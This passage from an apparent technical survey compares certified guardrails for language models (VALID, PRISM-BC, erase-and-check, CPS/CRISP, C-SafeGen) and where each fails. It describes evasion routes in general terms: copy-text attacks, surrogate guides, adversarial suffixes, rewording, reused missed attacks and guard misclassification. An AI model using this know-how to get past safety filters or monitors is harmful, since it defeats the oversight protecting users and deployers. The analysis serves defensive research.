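PRISM-BC may be easier than VALID to attack by asking L to copy text from the prompt. Under VALID, this tends to backfire because copying raises the log ratio. If PRISM-BC uses the logit once per token, any response with s(y) ≥ −k passes, even if L copied all of it. An attacker could look for a short passage that raises the logit of almost any response containing it, like the triggers of Wallace and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues left meaningless text out of their training data because they expected L's responses to be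 grammatical and coherent, but a user can ask L to repeat text that is neither.

A surrogate guide would also be fairly easy to build. The starting model and all the training sets are public, and training changes only about 5.6 million parameters in less than a day on a single processor. PRISM also lacks the defence that Emde and colleagues offered for VALID, that the guide has never learned the forbidden content. Llama-3.2 has presumably learned a good deal about tax, and PRISM's training only teaches it to give such text low scores.

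A proper test would start from a list of off-domain requests and search for prompts that get each one answered, using the guide's score to direct the search. It would have to measure several things:

- the share of requests for which the user receives a usable off-domain answer, as judged by people or a separate model, because a search on the logit alone could end in text that passes but helps nobody;
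- whether L actually writes the responses that score well, since a high-scoring text is harmless if no prompt produces it;
- the success rate for attackers with the guide's weights, with only a surrogate, and with only accept-or-refuse decisions, along with the number of queries each one needs;
- the false rejection rate on L's own answers at the same threshold, which was 8.6% for PRISM-BC, not the 0.1% for dataset answers;
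- the results of the same attacks on VALID, adapted to its rule and with the same number of queries.

If the researchers then trained the classifier on the responses the search found, they would need to run a new search against the retrained version. ACET, the image defence trained on optimised noise, withstood the search in its original paper but did far worse in a later study that used retrained models and stronger attacks.

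## Guarantees that depend on a classifier or on sampled prompts

VALID's certificate holds for every prompt but covers only one exact response at a time. Other guarantees cover whole classes of request, but only for prompts built in a certain way or drawn from a certain source. Most of this work is about harmful requests, though a deployer could use the same methods with a filter that recognises off-domain requests.

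### Erasing what an attacker added

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start from a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. An attacker can often fool such a filter by adding meaningless tokens to a harmful request. Their procedure, erase-and-check, tries to undo the addition. Against text added at the end, it works as follows:

1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
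2. The system erases the last token and the filter checks what is left. This repeats until the system has erased d tokens.
3. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

Suppose the request is "help hide my income", each word is one token, and the attacker adds two meaningless tokens. With d = 3, the filter checks texts of six, five, four and three tokens, and the four-token text is the original request. If the filter flags that request, the system rejects the prompt whichever two tokens the attacker chose.

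The general proof is the same argument. For any harmful request P and any suffix of at most d tokens, one of the checked texts is P itself. Therefore

probability that the system rejects P + suffix ≥ probability that the filter flags P.

The filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful requests, averaged over many requests, is a lower limit on the system's detection rate under attack. A deployer can measure this limit without running any attacks.

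Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on requests from AdvBench. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests as harmful. DistilBERT, a small model fine-tuned for the task, flagged all 120 requests held out from its training. These are also the certified rates for every d. DistilBERT needs the protection because, when it was used alone, a search for adversarial suffixes reduced its detection rate to zero with only 12 added tokens.

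One flagged text is enough for a rejection because the certificate covers only attempts to make a harmful prompt look safe, not the reverse, which few users would want. Randomised smoothing, a common way to certify image classifiers, instead takes a majority vote over altered copies of the input. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same texts could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

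The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. A typical AdvBench request has 16 tokens. If an attacker adds 20, the system has to check this many texts:

| Position of the added tokens | Texts to check | Most tokens erased in tests with DistilBERT | Safe prompts accepted in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | 30 | about 98% |
| In one block anywhere | 531 | 30 | 98.3% |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion | 6 | 99.2% |

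The block version took 0.3 seconds per prompt, but the scattered version took 28 seconds with only six erasures. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions without a certificate. One of these, which checks a random 30% of the shortened texts, caught more than 90% of attacked prompts. However, they had optimised those attacks against the filter alone, so attacks optimised against the faster version might evade it more often.

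Each extra check adds another chance of rejecting a safe prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts and 531 checks would reject 99.5%. Real errors overlap because the texts are so similar. DistilBERT had also been trained to classify shortened safe prompts as safe. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster as the number of checks grew.

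Fragments could be a bigger problem for a domain test. When a patient asks "How much should I deduct from my daily dose", erasing the last four words leaves "How much should I deduct", which sounds like a tax question. The safe prompts in these experiments were also easy, since ChatGPT wrote them as general-knowledge questions, such as how solar energy works.

If the filter erases at most three tokens (d = 3) and an attacker adds four to "help hide my income", every text it checks still contains at least one added token. The filter may flag one of these texts, but this isn't guaranteed. A deployer can remove this limit for suffixes by checking every possible shortening of the prompt, which takes only as many checks as the prompt has tokens. Erasing every possible block takes 666 erasures for a 36-token prompt but about two million for a 2,000-token prompt.

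If the filter misses the clean request, the certificate guarantees nothing, even against an attacker who adds no tokens. Llama 2, used as the filter, misses about 8% of the AdvBench requests. An attacker can also reword a request until the filter misses it, and the reworded version counts as a new clean request in the proof. If rewording lowers the filter's detection rate as sharply as it lowered refusals in the experiments by Lei and colleagues, the certified rate falls with it.

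### Bounding an average from a sample

The certified 92% is an average over one set of requests. To claim anything about future requests, a deployer has to allow for sampling error. Suppose a guard, meaning any system that blocks or passes text, misses 10 of 1,000 attacks drawn independently from one source. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, the true miss rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

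10/1,000 + √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.010 + 0.039 = 4.9%,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, which makes it loose for rare misses. An exact method for counts, due to Clopper and Pearson, gives about 1.7% for the same data.

Both bounds hold only if future attacks come from the same source as the sampled prompts, and an attacker can easily break that assumption. If the true miss rate is 1%, someone who draws attacks from that source needs about 100 tries on average to find one that the guard misses. If the guard always makes the same decision about the same text, that prompt will then work every time for anyone who has it. If half of next month's attacks are copies of it, the guard will miss at least half of that month's attacks, even though the certificate is still correct for the original source.

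Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to a guard that is itself a general language model. Its system prompt tells it what to block. Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so the deployer has no threshold to adjust and can only rewrite the system prompt. The aim is to pass as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen level α. Their simpler procedure, CPS, has four steps:

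1. An optimiser writes 20 candidate system prompts from a set of training examples.
2. The guard runs with each candidate on a separate set of labelled attacks, and CPS calculates an upper limit on each candidate's miss rate.
3. CPS discards every candidate whose limit is above α.
4. Of the rest, it picks the one that passes the most harmless inputs.

With 20 candidates, one could look safe by luck. CPS guards against this with Learn-then-Test, which treats each candidate as unsafe until the data show otherwise and divides the permitted chance of error among them. With α = 10%, a 10% permitted chance of error and 200 test attacks, a single candidate could miss up to 14 attacks and still qualify, but each of 20 candidates could miss at most nine.

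CPS found no prompt it could certify in four of twelve settings. A second procedure, CRISP, writes new candidates based on earlier results and succeeded in all twelve. Searching this way could fit the prompts too closely to the attacks used for certification, much as an attacker's search fits a text to one detector. The only feedback CRISP gets from those attacks is therefore whether they confirm the limit calculated from the training data and, if they don't, a rounded figure. Each failed check uses part of a fixed budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out.

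The table shows results on new test data from BIPIA, a set of texts in which attackers have hidden instructions for the model that reads them:

| Guard | Target α | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless passed | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
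| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | none certified | – | 1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | none certified | – | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

With the unoptimised system prompt, GPT-4o mini missed 60% of attacks and GPT-5.4 mini missed 38%. Every certified prompt stayed within its target on this dataset and the others.

These targets are far weaker than VALID's ε of 10⁻⁹, but they are broader because they count every missed attack, not just one exact text. Certifying a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ by sampling would hardly be practical, since 95% confidence would require about three billion labelled attacks without a miss.

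Jawad and colleagues also tested an attacker who may try up to 100 versions of each attack and succeeds if any version passes. With GPT-4o mini as the guard, the miss rate for a prompt from one ordinary optimiser rose to 80% after 40 versions. For CRISP's prompt at α = 10%, the rate stayed at or below 7%. However, CRISP's prompt also blocked 42% of harmless inputs, so part of its resistance may come from blocking many inputs of any kind. The researchers say their certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts or attackers who adapt.

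### A risk measured by the guard itself

A statistical certificate also depends on how misses are identified. Jawad and colleagues used labelled examples. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses the guard's own score, so a response that the guard gives a 98% probability of being safe has a risk of 0.02.

While the model writes a response, their system's guard scores the text so far at the end of each claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the score is too poor, the system deletes the claim and the model writes another. If this process gets stuck, the system disturbs the model's internal state to produce something different. The researchers run the whole system on calibration prompts, average the risk scores and add a margin for sampling error. This is a form of conformal risk control, a family of methods that turn results on a calibration sample into a limit on future risk. For an average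 risk of 1% over 1,000 prompts, their formula gives a limit of about 1.9% at 95% confidence.

The proof of the main theorem in *C-SafeGen* limits only the average risk over prompts, although the theorem reads as if it limited the risk for each prompt. The average risk can be 0.05 even if one prompt in 20 has a risk of 1.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on AdvBench and a similar benchmark, with suffixes optimised against the model that writes the responses. Every setting that they certified for an average risk of 0.10 stayed below that level. The system took about seven seconds per response, or under five when it reused earlier calculations, while choosing the safest of ten complete responses took more than 40. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and, according to the paper, 13 billion parameters. (Meta's published Llama 3.1 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion, so it is unclear what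 the larger one was.)

None of the suffixes targeted the guard, which both steers the writing and measures the risk of the result. If an attacker finds harmful text that the guard classifies as safe, the system delivers it and also records a low risk. Detecting this failure would require a separate judge, and the paper reports no test with one.

Repeated rewriting can make harmful responses more likely to get past the guard. Suppose a hostile prompt makes the model write a harmful response every time, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of them. A single check lets through 0.1%, but a system that rewrites until the guard approves a response always ends up returning a harmful one. VALID avoids this problem by stopping after T tries. Kang and colleagues prove that, without the disturbance step and under a further assumption about the guard, their system's responses follow exactly the distribution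 that unlimited rewriting would give. The proof doesn't cover the disturbance step, which might lead the model away from harmful text.

*C-SafeGen* acknowledges in its appendix that its certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guard and may fail on new kinds of query or attack.

### Policies that no guard can enforce exactly

A better guard would miss less, and one might hope for a guard that makes no mistakes at all. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that some policies rule this out. A policy here is a definite set of forbidden texts. An exact guard is a program that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some program can take any text and always finish with the right answer to whether it is forbidden. Their theorem concerns a language model that can produce every finite text:

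an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

A program that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose an exact guard exists. To determine whether a text w is forbidden, a program can run the language model on one prompt after another, with every possible sequence of random choices, until the model produces w. This search eventually ends because the model can produce every text. The program then runs the guard on w and that prompt. Because the guard is exact, its output shows whether w is forbidden, so the program decides the policy.

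Some policies are undecidable even though their definition is clear. One example is the rule "never output a program that would delete a file when run". A program could carry out a long calculation and then delete a file. Deciding whether it breaks the rule means deciding whether the calculation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, its builders could list the corrections in a table and have an exact guard, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

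Guards can still work well under the theorem, because infinitely many mistakes can be a tiny share of the texts that users meet. Amer and colleagues point out that their result gives no minimum error rate. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, do claim an unavoidable trade-off between security and usability, but as a hypothesis they tested on existing products, including one from their own company. A guard can also enforce several kinds of policy exactly. A list of banned phrases is decidable. So is any policy about texts of limited length, because a finite table could hold all the answers, although the table would be too large to build even for texts of 20 tokens. A monitor that checks every action of a running program can also stop it just before it deletes a file, without having to predict what the program will do.

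The theorem has little to do with why domain tests fail. Someone has to define which texts count as "health questions", and people will disagree about borderline cases. If a deployer defines the target domain as whatever a certain classifier accepts, the policy is decidable and the classifier enforces it perfectly, but the classifier could still accept tax advice. VALID doesn't conflict with the theorem, because it limits probabilities and doesn't guarantee that every good answer will pass.

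Amer and colleagues recommend that such policies specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the expected attacker. The certificates from CPS, CRISP and C-SafeGen cover the error rate and the use but not the attacker.

### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates can harm security. They focus mainly on certificates that cover a small distance around an input, like those for images. Such a certificate guarantees that every input within that distance gets the same label, but not that the label is right. An attacker can alter a picture of a dog until the classifier calls it a cat, and the classifier may then certify "cat" for every picture nearby. In the extreme case, a useless classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence can certify all of them.

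Cullen and colleagues conclude that a deployer who trusts a certificate may leave out other protections, even though the certificate covers only one kind of attack. They also conclude that certificates can help attackers by showing where no successful change exists, and so where not to search. They therefore want only trusted people to see the certificates.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. An earlier paper, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), defends such certificates (ℓp refers to ways of measuring the distance between two inputs). It calls resistance to small changes a minimal requirement in security-critical uses and argues that certification ends the cycle of attack and repair. The two positions are largely compatible, since a minimal requirement can be worth meeting even if it isn't enough. They disagree mostly about whether deployers will assume that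 meeting it is enough, and neither paper's mathematics can settle that because it depends on how people behave.

The objection about wrong labels applies only partly to text. Erase-and-check gives no guarantee about a prompt it accepts. It accepts a prompt when the filter flags none of the checked texts, which also happens when the filter fails to detect a harmful request. VALID certifies responses, so it can't certify an attacked input by mistake.

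The warning about helping attackers does apply to VALID. Anyone who knows k and T can calculate the guide's probability for a response from its atomic certificate. Publishing the certificate of every text in D_F would therefore reveal the scores that keeping the guide private is meant to hide, and would give attackers good training data for a surrogate. Publishing D_F and only the largest certificate reveals far less.

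The guarantees differ most in the inputs they cover:

| Guarantee | Inputs covered | Assumption | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image certificates (GOOD, ProoD) | Every picture within a set distance of a given one | The attacker makes only small changes | The attacker can start from a different picture |
| VALID | Every prompt, for one exact response at a time | The guide never reads the prompt | The limits for many wordings can add up to a whole subject |
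| Erase-and-check | A harmful request with up to d added tokens | The filter recognises the request without them | Rewording the request |
| CPS and CRISP | Attacks from the calibration source, on average | Future attacks come from the same source | Anyone can reuse a missed attack |
| C-SafeGen | Prompts from the calibration source, on average | The same, and the guard's scores are right | Rewriting can favour the guard's mistakes |
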